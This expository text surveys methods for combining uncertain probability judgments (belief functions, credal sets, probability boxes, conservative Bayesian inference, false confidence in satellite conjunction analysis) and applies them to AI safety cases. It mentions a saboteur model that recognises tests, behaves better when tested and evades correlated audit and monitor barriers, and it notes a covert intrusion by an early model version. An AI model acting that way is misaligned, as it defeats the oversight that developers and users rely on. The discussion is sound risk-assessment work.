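Dietrich and List warn that without external Bayesianity, someone could influence the result by choosing when to disclose information. A developer that controls access to the log could do this to reviewers who average their probabilities. But Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, question whether the property is always desirable, because an expert who gave the new evidence a higher probability may deserve more weight once it arrives. Averaging first has this effect, since it gives 38%, the same answer as updating first and then giving B 65% of the weight.

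Logarithmic pooling lets one assessor's zero override another's support. Applied to A's and B's triplets, it gives [0, 0, 1], because A assigns zero to "unsafe" and B assigns zero to "safe". The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the possibilities. Suppose two forecasters both give "no incident" a probability of 1/2, but one gives misuse 1/6 and misalignment 1/3, and the other reverses those two figures. Pooling over the three outcomes raises "no incident" to about 0.515, while pooling over just "incident" and "no incident" leaves it at 0.5.

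The cautious rule handles shared evidence within the theory of belief functions. Denœux (2007), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions Induced by Non Distinct Bodies*, breaks each assessment into simple pieces of evidence and gives each piece a weight, where a lower weight means stronger evidence. For a triplet [C, N, I], the weights are

I / (C + I) for the evidence in favour, and I / (N + I) for the evidence against.

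A's evidence for safety has a weight of 0.4, which gives safety a support of 0.6. A has no evidence against safety, so the weight against it is 1. Dempster's rule multiplies the weights from different sources, whereas the cautious rule takes the smallest. If five reviewers read A's transcripts and agree with A, the support for safety stays at 0.6 under the cautious rule but rises to 0.99 under Dempster's rule.

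The cautious rule requires reliable sources but not independent ones. When their evidence only partly overlaps, the rule can give too little support. In the earlier example of two teams that shared a doubt about test recognition, the correct support for safety was 0.72, while Dempster's rule gave 0.84 and the cautious rule would give 0.6. The cautious rule also doesn't resolve the disagreement between A and B. Their evidence supports opposite answers, so taking the smallest weight has the same effect as multiplying the weights, and the rescaled result is again [0.43, 0.29, 0.29].

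The cautious rule requires some ignorance in each assessment, so it doesn't apply directly to the triplets [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Denœux considers this a mild restriction because evidence is almost never conclusive, and even a coin is never perfectly balanced. Despite its name, the rule can give a possibility more mass than Dempster's rule does. In one of Denœux's examples with three possibilities, it gives one of them a mass of 0.6, compared with 0.42 under Dempster's rule.

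### Credal sets with no common point

If A's and B's masses are bounds on the probability that the model is safe, A's range is [0.6, 1] and B's is [0, 0.5]. An analyst who trusts both reviewers would take the intersection of the two ranges, which is empty. At least one reviewer is therefore wrong, but the analyst can't tell which from the ranges alone.

A narrow intersection can be more misleading than an empty one. If B's upper bound were 0.61, the intersection would be [0.6, 0.61], and the report would look very precise because the reviewers almost completely disagreed. Intersecting credal sets therefore has a problem much like the one Zadeh found in Dempster's rule, where a small overlap between conflicting opinions determines the whole answer.

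An analyst who assumes only that at least one reviewer is right would take the union, which contains every probability from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.6 to 1. The smallest single range that covers both is [0, 1]. Neither the intersection nor the union requires the reviewers to be independent, but here the intersection is empty and the range [0, 1] excludes no probability. That range also doesn't show that both reviewers found some evidence.

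Elkin and Pettigrew discuss Levi's argument for the wider range, that experts who disagree should suspend judgment among all the possible compromises between their opinions. When the experts start with point probabilities, the resulting range never extends beyond their opinions, and it is the same whether they update before or after pooling. But a single expert with an extreme view can stretch the range to something like [0.01, 0.99], and Elkin and Pettigrew find no settled way to give that expert less weight.

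A range that stays within the experts' opinions can also be too narrow. If the two experts at 15% and 20% had separate evidence and a shared prior of 10%, the correct combined probability would be 28%, which is outside the range of their opinions. The width of a range therefore doesn't guarantee that an analyst has handled the evidence correctly.

### Modelling the disagreement

When two ranges have no common point, the analyst can ask why. A and B differ over whether the model's reasoning shows that it recognised the tests. Suppose both accept that A's range is right if the model did not recognise the tests and B's is right if it did. If r is the probability of recognition, the range for safety is

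[0.6 × (1 − r), 1 − 0.5 × r].

With r = 0.5, the range is [0.3, 0.75], the same belief and plausibility as the plain average. With r = 0.1 it is [0.54, 0.95], and with r = 0.9 it is [0.06, 0.55]. If the analyst can say only that r is between 0.2 and 0.6, the range is [0.24, 0.9]. Further tests of recognition could narrow this wide range, whereas the range [0, 1] doesn't show what to test.

This approach works only if the reviewers agree on why they disagree. They might also disagree about how a saboteur would behave, or one of them might have misread the transcripts. The analyst would then need to add more cases to the model, and there may be little evidence for their probabilities. An analyst can also give too much weight to one cause of disagreement because it is easy to model.

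The alternative is to report the two assessments separately. Elkin and Pettigrew describe a version of this for point probabilities, where the group keeps each expert's distribution without adding compromises between them. This avoids the false correlations that averaging can create. For A and B, a report could give the ranges [0.6, 1] and [0, 0.5] with each reviewer's reasons. Readers would then see that neither reviewer puts the probability of safety between 0.5 and 0.6, which the range [0, 1] conceals. Whoever decides whether to release the model would still have to act on both ranges.

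## Probability bounds in engineering risk assessment

Engineers often need to calculate with ranges as well as report them. The chance that a plant fails depends on many components. An analyst may know each component's failure rate only roughly, and know even less about whether the components tend to fail together. Probability bounds analysis includes this uncertainty in the calculation, so the result is also a range. *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003), a report for the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, explains the method's basic tool, the probability box or p-box.

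A cumulative distribution gives the probability that a quantity is at or below each possible value. A probability box is a pair of bounds on an unknown cumulative distribution. Suppose the time a monitor takes to catch a misbehaving AI agent follows an exponential distribution, a standard model of waiting times, but the analyst knows only that the average is between 2 and 5 hours. The probability that the monitor needs more than 10 hours is e^(−10/average), which is between 0.007 and 0.135. Repeating this calculation for every length of time gives the whole box. The slope of the two bounds reflects aleatoric uncertainty, because some agents take longer to catch than others, and the gap between them reflects epistemic uncertainty about the average.

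If the analyst does not know the shape of the distribution either, the range widens to between 0 and 0.5. When the average is at most 5 hours, no more than half the cases can take over 10 hours, because otherwise those cases alone would push the average above 5. An analyst can also build a box from measurements, a set of priors, or a model of quantities that are easier to estimate.

A p-box contains less information than the formalisms it comes from. It is a simple kind of credal set. A belief function that assigns its masses to intervals of numbers determines exactly one p-box, but many belief functions can share the same p-box. Engineers accept this loss of information because p-boxes are much easier to calculate with.

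### Two barriers that may fail together

*Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004), a second Sandia report, deals with components that may not fail independently. Suppose a developer relies on an audit before release and a monitor afterwards to catch a saboteur model. The audit misses a saboteur with probability a, and the monitor with probability b. The developer wants to know the probability that both miss it.

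Both barriers can fail only when each of them does, so the probability of a joint failure is at most the smaller of a and b. For the lower bound, we use the fact that

P(at least one fails) = a + b − P(both fail).

The left side cannot exceed 1, so P(both fail) is at least a + b − 1. It also cannot be negative. Together these give the Fréchet bounds:

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(a, b).

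The mathematician Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that nobody can narrow these bounds without information about how the two events depend on each other.

If each barrier fails with probability 0.01 and the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Without assuming independence, that probability can be anywhere from 0 to 0.01. At the upper end, every saboteur that gets past the audit also gets past the monitor, so the second barrier adds nothing. A third barrier with the same failure rate would lower the probability under independence to one in a million but leave the upper bound at 0.01. The same arithmetic applies when the safety case for an AI model relies on several claims.

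Even weak dependence between the two failures can greatly increase their joint probability. If their correlation is r, the joint probability is 0.0001 + 0.0099r, so a correlation of 0.1 gives about 0.0011, eleven times the figure under independence. Dependence has much less effect on the probability that at least one barrier fails, which is 0.0199 under independence and between 0.01 and 0.02 under any dependence.

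Analysts sometimes know the direction of the dependence but not its size. For example, components from one manufacturer with the same repair history are more likely to fail together than independent ones. The failures of an audit and a monitor are probably also positively dependent, since a model skilled enough to deceive one has a better chance of deceiving the other. Assuming positive dependence raises the lower bound to 0.0001, but the upper bound, which matters more for safety, stays at 0.01. To lower it, the developer needs evidence about how the monitor performs on saboteurs that have passed the audit. If the monitor misses at most 20% of those, the joint probability is at most 0.002.

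### Demonstrations

Ferson and colleagues test the method on a textbook pressure tank. A pump forces air into the tank, and a pressure switch stops the pump when the tank is full. The tank bursts if its wall fails, if the relay that controls the pump motor fails, or if the pressure switch and any part of the emergency shutdown circuit both fail. The six components have failure probabilities between 5 in a million and 1 in 10,000 per use.

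| Assumption about dependence | Probability of rupture per use |
|---|---|
| All failures independent | 0.000035 |
| Specific assumptions for most failures | 0.00003499 to 0.00003504 |
| Unknown between pressure switch and shutdown circuit | 0.000035 to 0.000135 |
| Unknown everywhere | 0.00003 to 0.00014 |

Nearly all the width in the last two rows comes from uncertainty about how often the pressure switch and the shutdown circuit fail together. The switch fails with probability 0.0001, and some part of the circuit fails with probability 0.00016. If these failures are independent, they occur together less than twice in 100 million uses. Without that assumption, they could occur together as often as once in 10,000 uses. An engineer who found the last range too wide would therefore know to investigate the dependence between these two failures. The tank is an illustrative example, however,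 and no real plant relied on the result.

Experts can also supply ranges directly. In *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009) asked scientists about five possible large changes, such as the melting of the Greenland ice sheet and the dieback of the Amazon rainforest. Each expert first said whether triggering the change was more likely than not, then ruled out verbal labels that didn't match their beliefs, and finally gave a lower and an upper probability for each of three levels of warming. Nine of the 52 participants declined to give probabilities.

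A third of the ranges covered at least half the scale from 0 to 1. To combine the ranges, Kriegler and colleagues averaged the bounds from the experts who rated their own knowledge of each change most highly. They had no good grounds for weighting these experts equally, so they let each weight vary between zero and twice an equal share and took the most extreme results. The lower probability of triggering at least one of the five changes was 0.16 for warming of 2–4 °C above the level of 2000, and 0.56 for more than 4 °C. Equal weights would have given 0.36 and 0.69. The upper probability was about 1 in all these cases.

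Even the most cautious reading of the experts' estimates put the probability of large climate changes well above the few percent that some economic assessments had given climate catastrophes, although a large physical change need not cause an equally large economic loss. Kriegler and colleagues hoped to inform climate policy, but they report no decision that their ranges changed. Their method would be less helpful to an AI developer, who needs a low upper probability of disaster to support a safety claim. The climate experts' lower probabilities were high enough to support a warning, but the experts could rule out almost nothing at the upper end.

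### From demonstrations to decisions

Food safety comes closer to using probability bounds routinely. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union, allows its scientists to express overall uncertainty as probabilities, distributions or probability bounds, according to its *Reporting uncertainty analysis*. Pedersen (2017), in *Pilot study on uncertainty analysis in EFSA Reasoned Opinions*, tested a draft of EFSA's uncertainty guidance on assessments of pesticide residue limits. The study found probability bounds analysis a relatively simple way to combine uncertainties, but warned that routine assessments might need more specific procedures. In EFSA's *New uncertainty approach to make advice ‘more transparent and robust’*, the head of its risk assessment department reports that officials responsible for plant health find explicit uncertainty analysis helpful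 in their decisions. This supports stating uncertainty openly, but doesn't show that bounds helped more than ordinary probabilities would have.

Confidence in a failure bound had a clearer influence on the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s, though the reasoning was informal. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) reports that the plant's safety case originally required the reactor's main protection system, which ran on software, to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. Nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software and could support a stronger reliability claim than before.

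The regulators accepted the weaker figure of 1 in 1,000 based on the development process and extensive analysis of the code. Later statistical testing supported it with high confidence. At one stage, the argument seems to have been that the experts were reasonably confident of 1 in 10,000, so 1 in 1,000 was cautious enough to treat as true. Nobody had shown that this kind of rounding was valid, or specified how confident the experts had to be.

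### How much doubt adds to a failure probability

Bishop and colleagues later worked out when such rounding is valid. Their method, now called conservative Bayesian inference, needs only one or two facts about the prior from the expert and then finds the worst prior that fits them.

Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a system's probability of failure on demand is at most 0.0001, and will say nothing more. The worst distribution consistent with this puts the 99% at exactly 0.0001 and the other 1% on a system that always fails. The expected probability of failure is then

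0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0101.

If the claimed bound is y and the doubt about it is x, the worst-case probability of failure on the next demand is y(1 − x) + x. The expert's statement defines a credal set, and 0.0101 is the upper probability that the next demand fails.

The result is about a hundred times the claimed bound, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. Strengthening the claim to one failure in a billion would still leave the result at about 0.01. The expert would need 99.91% confidence in the original claim to justify a result of even 0.001. Bishop and colleagues themselves consider the method too conservative to be useful with prior beliefs alone.

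The bound is harsh partly because it assumes that a system is certain to fail whenever the claim about it is wrong. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) uses a milder assumption in a hypothetical example about airliners. If 90% of newly certified aircraft types have at most 1 accident in 10 million flights, but the other 10% have 1 in 100, a passenger flying on a new type faces an accident risk of about 1 in 1,000.

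Strigini recommends adding a backup claim, a weaker bound that would probably hold even if the main one failed. Let the expert in the earlier example also be 99.9% confident that the failure probability is at most 0.01. The worst distribution now puts 99% at 0.0001, 0.9% at 0.01 and only 0.1% on certain failure:

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.009 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 1 ≈ 0.0012.

The backup claim cuts the worst case by a factor of more than eight. Strigini notes that regulators like to see such claims in safety analyses, even though they would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain.

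Failure-free operation helps even more. For an expert who claims a failure probability of at most 0.0005, Bishop and colleagues calculate these worst-case values:

| Demands without failure | Prior confidence 90% | Prior confidence 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1005 | 0.0105 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.00085 |
| 50 | 0.0013 | 0.00057 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00050 |

The first few successes lower the worst case most because they rule out the most extreme failure rates. A system that always fails cannot complete a single demand, and one that fails half the time is unlikely to complete ten in a row. For the earlier claim, with 99% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.0001, the same calculation lowers the worst case from 0.0101 to about 0.00011 after 300 tasks without a failure.

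The worst case never falls below the bound in the expert's original claim, however many successes follow, because the method places all the favourable probability exactly at that bound. It can fall below it if the expert gives some prior probability to the system having no faults. With a 50% prior probability of no faults and the same 99% confidence in the 0.0005 bound, the worst case after 1,000 demands without failure is 0.00019. Bishop and colleagues think that, for a simple, formally verified program, experts would find a probability of no faults easier to defend than a precise belief about tiny failure rates.

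The worst-case figure is valid only for the question that produced it, so each question needs its own worst prior. The expert is 99% confident that each demand fails with probability at most 0.0001, so the chance of surviving 1,000 demands is at least 0.99 × 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90. Reusing the 0.0101 from before any testing would wrongly give (1 − 0.0101)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004.

### Objections from engineers

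The most common complaint is that the bounds are too wide to use. Robert Williamson, an early developer of these calculations (not the philosopher Jon Williamson), acknowledged in 1989 that the bounds "can rapidly become quite loose" even in simple problems. He took this as a warning about how much narrower results had depended on assuming independence. Ferson and colleagues agree, and say that an analyst who wants a narrower answer should find evidence for it. That is a good reply when such evidence can be obtained, but a regulator still has to decide when it can't, and a range from 0 to 0.01 may include both acceptable and unacceptable risks.

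Some of the width comes from careless calculation. For two independent events with probabilities a and b, the chance that at least one occurs is a + b − ab. If a and b can each range from 0 to 1, applying range arithmetic term by term gives an answer from −1 to 2, because it treats each repeated letter as a separate quantity. Writing the formula as 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), where each letter appears only once, gives the correct range from 0 to 1. In large models the analyst can't always rearrange the formula this way, and finding the narrowest valid bounds can take an impractical amount of computing. Valid bounds that are wider than necessary take only about four calculations per uncertain input.

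Many engineers prefer sensitivity analysis, which varies the inputs to see how much the answer changes. This often works well. In one of Ferson and colleagues' own examples, about 200 randomly chosen pairs of inputs, together with the four combinations of extreme values, gave the same range as the interval method to three digits. But sampling can miss a bad combination, especially with many inputs, so it can understate the range but never overstate it. Varying only the failure rates also doesn't show the effect of dependence. In the two-barrier system, raising or lowering both rates by 10% changes the answer calculated under independence by about a fifth, while dropping the independence assumption can multiply it by 100.

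Ordinary probability also has a reasonable defence. Engineers usually want the order of magnitude of a risk, and a single figure supplies it for the pressure tank. When Ferson and colleagues replaced the six failure rates with ranges and kept their specific assumptions about dependence, they got 0.000029 to 0.000041, within a fifth of the traditional 0.000035. An analyst can also put a probability on the existence of a common cause. If there is a 5% chance that the two AI barriers always fail together and a 95% chance that they are independent, the joint failure probability is 0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0006. This is more useful than "0 to 0.01" if the 5% has some support. Ferson and Siegrist complain in *Verified computation with probabilities* that analysts usually assume precise inputs and independence for mathematical convenience, and an unsupported 5% would be open to the same criticism.

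The risk researcher Terje Aven argues instead that readers cannot tell from a number how good the knowledge behind it is. He recommends that analysts assess that knowledge separately, by asking whether the assumptions are reasonable, whether experts agree, whether there are enough reliable data, and whether anyone understands the phenomenon well enough to predict it. On this view, lower and upper probabilities need a description of their basis as much as a single probability does.

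Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, turn this into a procedure. They call a claim true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong, or if somebody can reliably control or check the assumption. They call every other claim uncertain. In their example, a machine-learning tool is as good as human experts at finding cracks in the same images. But experts might find more cracks by inspecting the structure in person, so the claim that the tool matches a physical inspection is uncertain.

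Hafver and colleagues warn that probabilities would suggest more precision than the knowledge supports. Their procedure avoids this, but it can't distinguish a small remaining doubt from a large one. If Anthropic's argument about Opus 4.6 had depended on the claim that METR graded "Uncertain", the three-valued rule would have made the conclusion uncertain, even though METR agreed with that conclusion. The procedure is also untested on real cases. It seems best suited to finding which claims need more work, but a decision about release also requires some idea of how likely the remaining doubts are to matter.

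### Conditions that AI models do not meet

Engineers can bound the probability that the pressure tank bursts because they know its parts, which combinations of failures would burst it, and roughly how often each part fails. Nobody has a comparable list of parts and failure rates for an AI model. The 0.01 for the audit and the monitor would be a guess, perhaps based on exercises with deliberately misaligned models that are weaker than the one under review. Fréchet bounds avoid the assumption of independence, but they don't correct errors in the inputs.

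Conservative Bayesian inference requires prior confidence in the system. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, explain why aviation needs this confidence. Testing alone would take about 115,000 years to support a critical failure rate of one per billion hours. If engineers are already 95% confident that the software has no critical faults, a period without failures supports a prediction covering a period about ten times as long. Their confidence comes from understanding almost completely how the system works, its hazards and how the design removes them. The closest equivalent for an AI model is a prior belief that it has no dangerous goals, such as Reviewer A's 90%, but developers have no design document or proof to base it on.

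The method's rapid progress after clean tests also depends on two assumptions that Bishop and colleagues state: the tests represent real use, and the checker notices every failure. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found that a related assumption, that test results are independent and identically distributed, can make an assessment "extremely optimistic". Software can be very likely to pass a long series of tests and still have a high failure rate. Their version of conservative inference lets an assessor include doubts about this assumption, and they apply it to a nuclear protection system.

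Reactor software does not behave better because it is being tested, but a saboteur model might. If the expert's 1% doubt is entirely about the possibility that the model recognises tests, the worst case stays at about 0.01 after the 300 clean tasks instead of falling to 0.00011.

Experience in service could replace some of this missing evidence. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024), the worst-case risk falls as a new system operates without accidents, which supports the existing practice of introducing systems in small numbers. The improvement can be slow. With 80% confidence in a failure probability of at most 1 in 100,000, it takes about 1,000 accident-free missions to reduce the worst-case risk to 1 in 10,000. Operators must also detect accidents and near misses, which is hard when misbehaviour is covert. Anthropic did not find the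 January intrusion by an early version of Opus 4.6 until August. Developers also replace their models often, and experience with one model supports claims about its successor only if the two are similar in relevant ways.

Bishop and colleagues suggest that companies and regulators study how often past safety claims were wrong, and how badly. Aviation has decades of incident reports and mandatory corrections for such a study, but frontier AI has only a few published risk reports, which give little basis for choosing between 1% and 10% doubt about the next one.

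A system that uses AI can still meet some of these conditions. *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Popov, 2026) covers conservative Bayesian inference for self-driving cars, including the effects of different road conditions and perception errors. Cars can accumulate many miles and their crashes are usually easy to notice, but neither advantage applies when assessing the risk of covert sabotage by a language model.

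Sizewell B also had a second protection system that was simpler than the first and used different technology, so engineers had reason to expect few shared failures. A developer that uses one language model to monitor another has less reason to expect this, particularly if the same company trained both on similar data. To claim 0.0001 for such a pair, the developer would need direct evidence that the monitor catches what the audit misses.

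## Satellite collisions and the false confidence theorem

Satellite operators, unlike AI auditors, have an explicit model of their measurement errors, but the collision probabilities they calculate from it can still mislead. When tracking data get worse, the calculated probability of a collision can fall even if two satellites are heading straight for each other, which engineers call probability dilution. In *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) trace this to a general property of probabilities derived from data, and argue that safety analysts need belief functions or something similar instead.

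### How worse tracking lowers the probability

Suppose two satellites with a combined radius R of 10 m are about to pass each other, so they collide if their centres come within 10 m. Operators estimate the satellites' relative position at closest approach, in a plane at right angles to their relative motion. The estimate has a normally distributed error with standard deviation S in each of the plane's two directions. The usual method centres a bell-shaped distribution on the estimate and finds how much of it lies inside the 10-metre circle. If the best estimate is a direct hit, the answer is

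P(collision) = 1 − e^(−R²/2S²).

An error of 100 m gives a probability of about 0.005, and an error of 1,000 m gives about 0.00005. The larger error spreads the distribution over 100 times the area, which leaves about a hundredth as much of it inside the circle.

| Position error S | Estimated direct hit | Estimated miss of 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.39 | 0.00001 |
| 35 m | 0.04 | 0.015 |
| 100 m | 0.005 | 0.0044 |
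| 1,000 m | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

With an estimated miss of 50 m, the collision probability is low at both ends of the table, but for different reasons. At 10 m the data show that the satellites will almost certainly miss, while at 1,000 m the data show very little. Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events*, compare this with two cars in a large car park. Someone who knows that the cars are at opposite ends can be confident that they aren't side by side. Someone who knows only that both are in the car park would also think they are unlikely to be side by side, but without knowing where either one is parked. When the probability is below the threshold for action, Hejduk and colleagues label the situation "Safe" if the data are good and "No Conclusion" if they are poor.

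Dilution would make sense if the satellites themselves moved at random. Balch and colleagues give the example of a satellite that is on a collision course and has a poorly controlled thruster. A strong push in a random direction would probably prevent the collision, but a noisier radar reading does not change the satellite's path.

### What the thresholds miss

NASA's collision-avoidance team normally recommends a manoeuvre when the probability of collision exceeds 1 in 10,000. In the example, an estimated direct hit gives a probability well above that threshold when the tracking error is 100 m, but below it when the error is 1,000 m. No other estimate gives a higher probability than a direct hit, so once the error exceeds about 707 m, no tracking result could trigger a manoeuvre.

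Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, give an approximate formula for how often a threshold T would catch a real direct hit:

P(detection) ≈ 1 − 2TS²/R², or 0 if this is negative.

With T = 1 in 10,000 and a radius of 10 m, the threshold detects 98% of direct hits when the error is 100 m, half when it is 500 m, and none when it exceeds 707 m. Morris and colleagues estimate from 2021 to 2024 tracking records that the average detection rate is 71% for NASA's Terra satellite, 39% for the Fermi space telescope and 70% for the weather satellite NOAA 20.

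Balch and colleagues reach similar results with a NASA threshold of 4.4 in 10,000. When the error is ten times the combined radius, the threshold flags 91.2% of direct hits. At 20 times it flags 64.8%, and beyond about 34 times it flags none. They say that errors above ten times the radius are typical, because tracking errors are usually hundreds of metres. At exactly ten times, an analyst who takes the probabilities at face value will be at least 99.5% confident that the satellites will miss, whatever the data show.

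More collisions can be detected in advance with a lower threshold. SpaceX (2026) reports moving its Starlink satellites when the probability exceeds 3 in 10 million, which in the example would trigger a manoeuvre for errors up to about 13 km. Its satellites made 207,152 manoeuvres in six months under this threshold and some further rules based on miss distance. But with any fixed threshold, the share of collisions detected still depends on the quality of the data.

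### The false confidence theorem

The theorem applies to additive beliefs, where the belief in a claim and the belief in its denial always sum to 1. It covers any method that turns data into a probability distribution over an unknown quantity θ, provided the distribution is continuous and its density has a finite peak. Most Bayesian posteriors in practical use qualify. The theorem states:

For any true value θ and any α and p between 0 and 1, there is a set A that does not contain θ but has probability at least p of receiving a belief of at least 1 − α from the data.

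The false claim is "θ is in A". Because A can depend on θ, α and p, the theorem doesn't imply false confidence in any particular claim, such as "these satellites will miss". It also doesn't imply that most confident beliefs are false.

A simple measurement shows why the theorem is true. Suppose a rod is exactly 100 cm long, and an analyst measures it with a standard error of 1 cm. The analyst's distribution for the length is a bell curve centred on the measurement, with a density that never exceeds 0.4 per centimetre. The interval from 99.99 to 100.01 cm is 0.02 cm wide, so the analyst gives it a belief of at most 0.8%. By additivity, the analyst must then give at least 99.2% to the false claim that the length is outside this interval, whatever the measurement was. The general proof likewise takes A to be everything outside a small enough region around the true value.

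Nobody would ask about that interval without already knowing the answer. Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, accepts that the theorem proves only that such hypotheses exist and that some cases are obvious, which is partly why most statisticians have not taken the theorem very seriously. The satellite case is more troubling because the satellites' size determines the small region, which operators have good reason to care about.

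Other practical questions have the same structure. *An exposition of the false confidence theorem* (Carmichael and Williams, 2018) finds that the more extreme cases of false confidence involve non-linear combinations of several unknowns, such as a distance calculated from two coordinates. In one of Martin's examples, an object is 1 unit from the origin, and the measurement error is 1 unit in each of two directions. The usual calculation always gives more than 60% probability to the false claim that the object is farther away than it is. Claims about which side of a straight line the object is on don't have this problem.

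### A limit on belief in false claims

Balch and colleagues propose a standard called the Martin–Liu validity criterion. For every false claim A and every α between 0 and 1, it requires

P(Bel(A) ≥ 1 − α) ≤ α.

A method that meets the criterion gives any given false claim a belief of 95% or more in at most 5% of possible datasets. No additive method covered by the theorem can do this for every false claim. With α = 0.05 and p = 0.9, for example, the theorem implies that some false claim gets at least 95% belief in at least 90% of datasets. Meeting the criterion therefore requires non-additive belief, but non-additivity isn't enough, because a method that is only slightly non-additive could be almost as misleading.

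Ordinary confidence regions meet the criterion if analysts read them as belief functions. A 95% confidence region is built to contain the true value in 95% of repeated datasets. The analyst gives a belief of 0.95 to any claim that is true everywhere in the region and 0 to every other claim. In the satellite example, the region is a circle around the estimate with a radius of about 2.45 × S. With an estimated direct hit and an error of 1,000 m, the circle includes both collisions and misses, so "collision" and "no collision" each have a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. With an estimated miss of 50 m and an error of 10 m, the circle extends 24.5 m from the estimate and the nearest collision point is 40 m away, so "no collision" gets a belief of 0.95.

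Balch and colleagues suggest drawing an ellipsoid around each satellite's estimated position and moving a satellite whenever the gap between the ellipsoids is no larger than the satellites' combined radius. If each ellipsoid extends four standard deviations, this rule would miss at most 0.227% of impending collisions, even if the satellites' tracking errors are dependent. The guarantee assumes that the errors are normally distributed and unbiased, which may not hold for predictions made far in advance.

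### Replies from statisticians and operators

*Confidence in confidence distributions!* (Cunen, Hjort and Schweder, 2020) argues that additive beliefs can avoid false confidence about whether two satellites will collide. It uses a confidence distribution, which resembles a Bayesian posterior but has intervals that contain the true value at the stated rate over repeated datasets. In the paper's simulations, the satellites' combined radius is 2.00 and the true distance between them is 1.99, so they barely collide. As tracking gets noisier, the Bayesian method assigns over 95% confidence to a miss increasingly often, while the confidence distribution does so in only about 5% of datasets.

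This shows that an analyst can avoid false confidence in one important claim while keeping probabilities additive. The theorem still applies to other claims, and Cunen and colleagues limit their guarantee to statements about intervals. The resulting figure is also hard to use as a probability. With an estimated miss of 50 m and an error of 1,000 m, their formula gives 99.9% confidence in a collision between the 10-metre satellites. This figure means that the data are highly compatible with a collision, but an operator who multiplied it by the cost of losing a satellite would badly overestimate the expected loss.

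A Bayesian can reply that a low probability is correct when the data are poor, because nearly all close approaches are misses. If operators ignore 20,000 approaches that each have a 0.00005 probability of collision, and those probabilities are accurate, they should expect about one collision. They would miss any collision in this group because every approach falls below their threshold for acting, but 0.00005 would still be the right probability for each approach. Balch and colleagues calculate how often an operator would detect a collision that is going to happen, but an operator with one set of data needs to know how likely a collision is. If one loss in 20,000 approaches is too many, the operator should lower the threshold or pay for better tracking.

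This reply is convincing only if the prior is reasonable. Morris and colleagues explain that the standard calculation assumes, before any tracking, that every relative position on an infinite plane is equally likely, which makes the prior probability of a collision effectively zero. If instead all positions within 5 km are equally likely, the prior probability is (10/5,000)² = 0.000004. Tracking that estimates a direct hit with an error of 1,000 m raises this about twelvefold, to 0.00005, and completely useless tracking leaves it unchanged. Under the infinite prior, the probability keeps falling towards zero as the error grows.

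A better prior is hard to find. Morris and colleagues tried to fit one to the Hubble Space Telescope's records, but it fit so poorly that they suspected a mistake in their own work. They also expected the standard prior to underestimate long-run risk, but for the satellite ICESat-2, the standard probabilities added up to a much higher risk than a model of orbiting debris predicted. At least one of the two methods is therefore inaccurate.

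Operators object to the alternatives mainly because they would flag too many events. Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, examined records of NASA-protected satellites at altitudes of 600–800 km. One day before closest approach, about 1.1 events per satellite per year exceeded the 1 in 10,000 threshold. A rule based on three-standard-deviation ellipses would have flagged 78. Manoeuvres use fuel and interrupt missions, and operators already accept the risk from many more dangerous objects that are too small to track. NASA therefore assumes a miss unless there is good evidence of a collision. This is a reasonable policy for deciding when to move a satellite, but "No Conclusion" still doesn't mean "Safe".

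### Belief and plausibility in orbit

In *Treatment of epistemic uncertainty in conjunction analysis with Dempster-Shafer theory*, Sánchez, Vasile and colleagues (2024) apply belief functions to the series of warnings that satellite operators receive before each close approach. These warnings update the estimated miss distance and its error. The researchers build probability boxes from the warnings, divide the boxes into intervals with masses, and calculate the belief and plausibility that the collision probability exceeds 1 in 10,000.

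Their system then sorts each event into one of six classes, depending on the plausibility, the gap between belief and plausibility, and the time left before the encounter. If a high collision probability is plausible but the gap is large, the system recommends more measurements if there is time and a manoeuvre if there isn't. If the gap is small, it recommends preparing a manoeuvre and carrying it out as the encounter approaches. If a high collision probability isn't plausible, no manoeuvre is needed.

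In one real high-risk event, the system recommended a manoeuvre about two and a half days before closest approach, which matched the European Space Agency's eventual decision. In a low-risk event, no evidence supported a collision probability above the threshold, and both the system and the agency recommended no action. Sánchez and colleagues found their system more conservative than the agency's practice. They had few or no confirmed high-risk events to tune it with, so the results don't show that the extra caution would prevent collisions.

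The system doesn't remove dilution either, because its belief and plausibility concern the usual collision probability. If every position error consistent with the messages were above 707 m, no collision probability for the 10-metre satellites could reach 1 in 10,000. The plausibility of exceeding the threshold would be zero, so shortly before the encounter the system would recommend no action. Unlike a confidence region, which measures uncertainty about where the satellites are, the system measures uncertainty about the inputs to the calculation.

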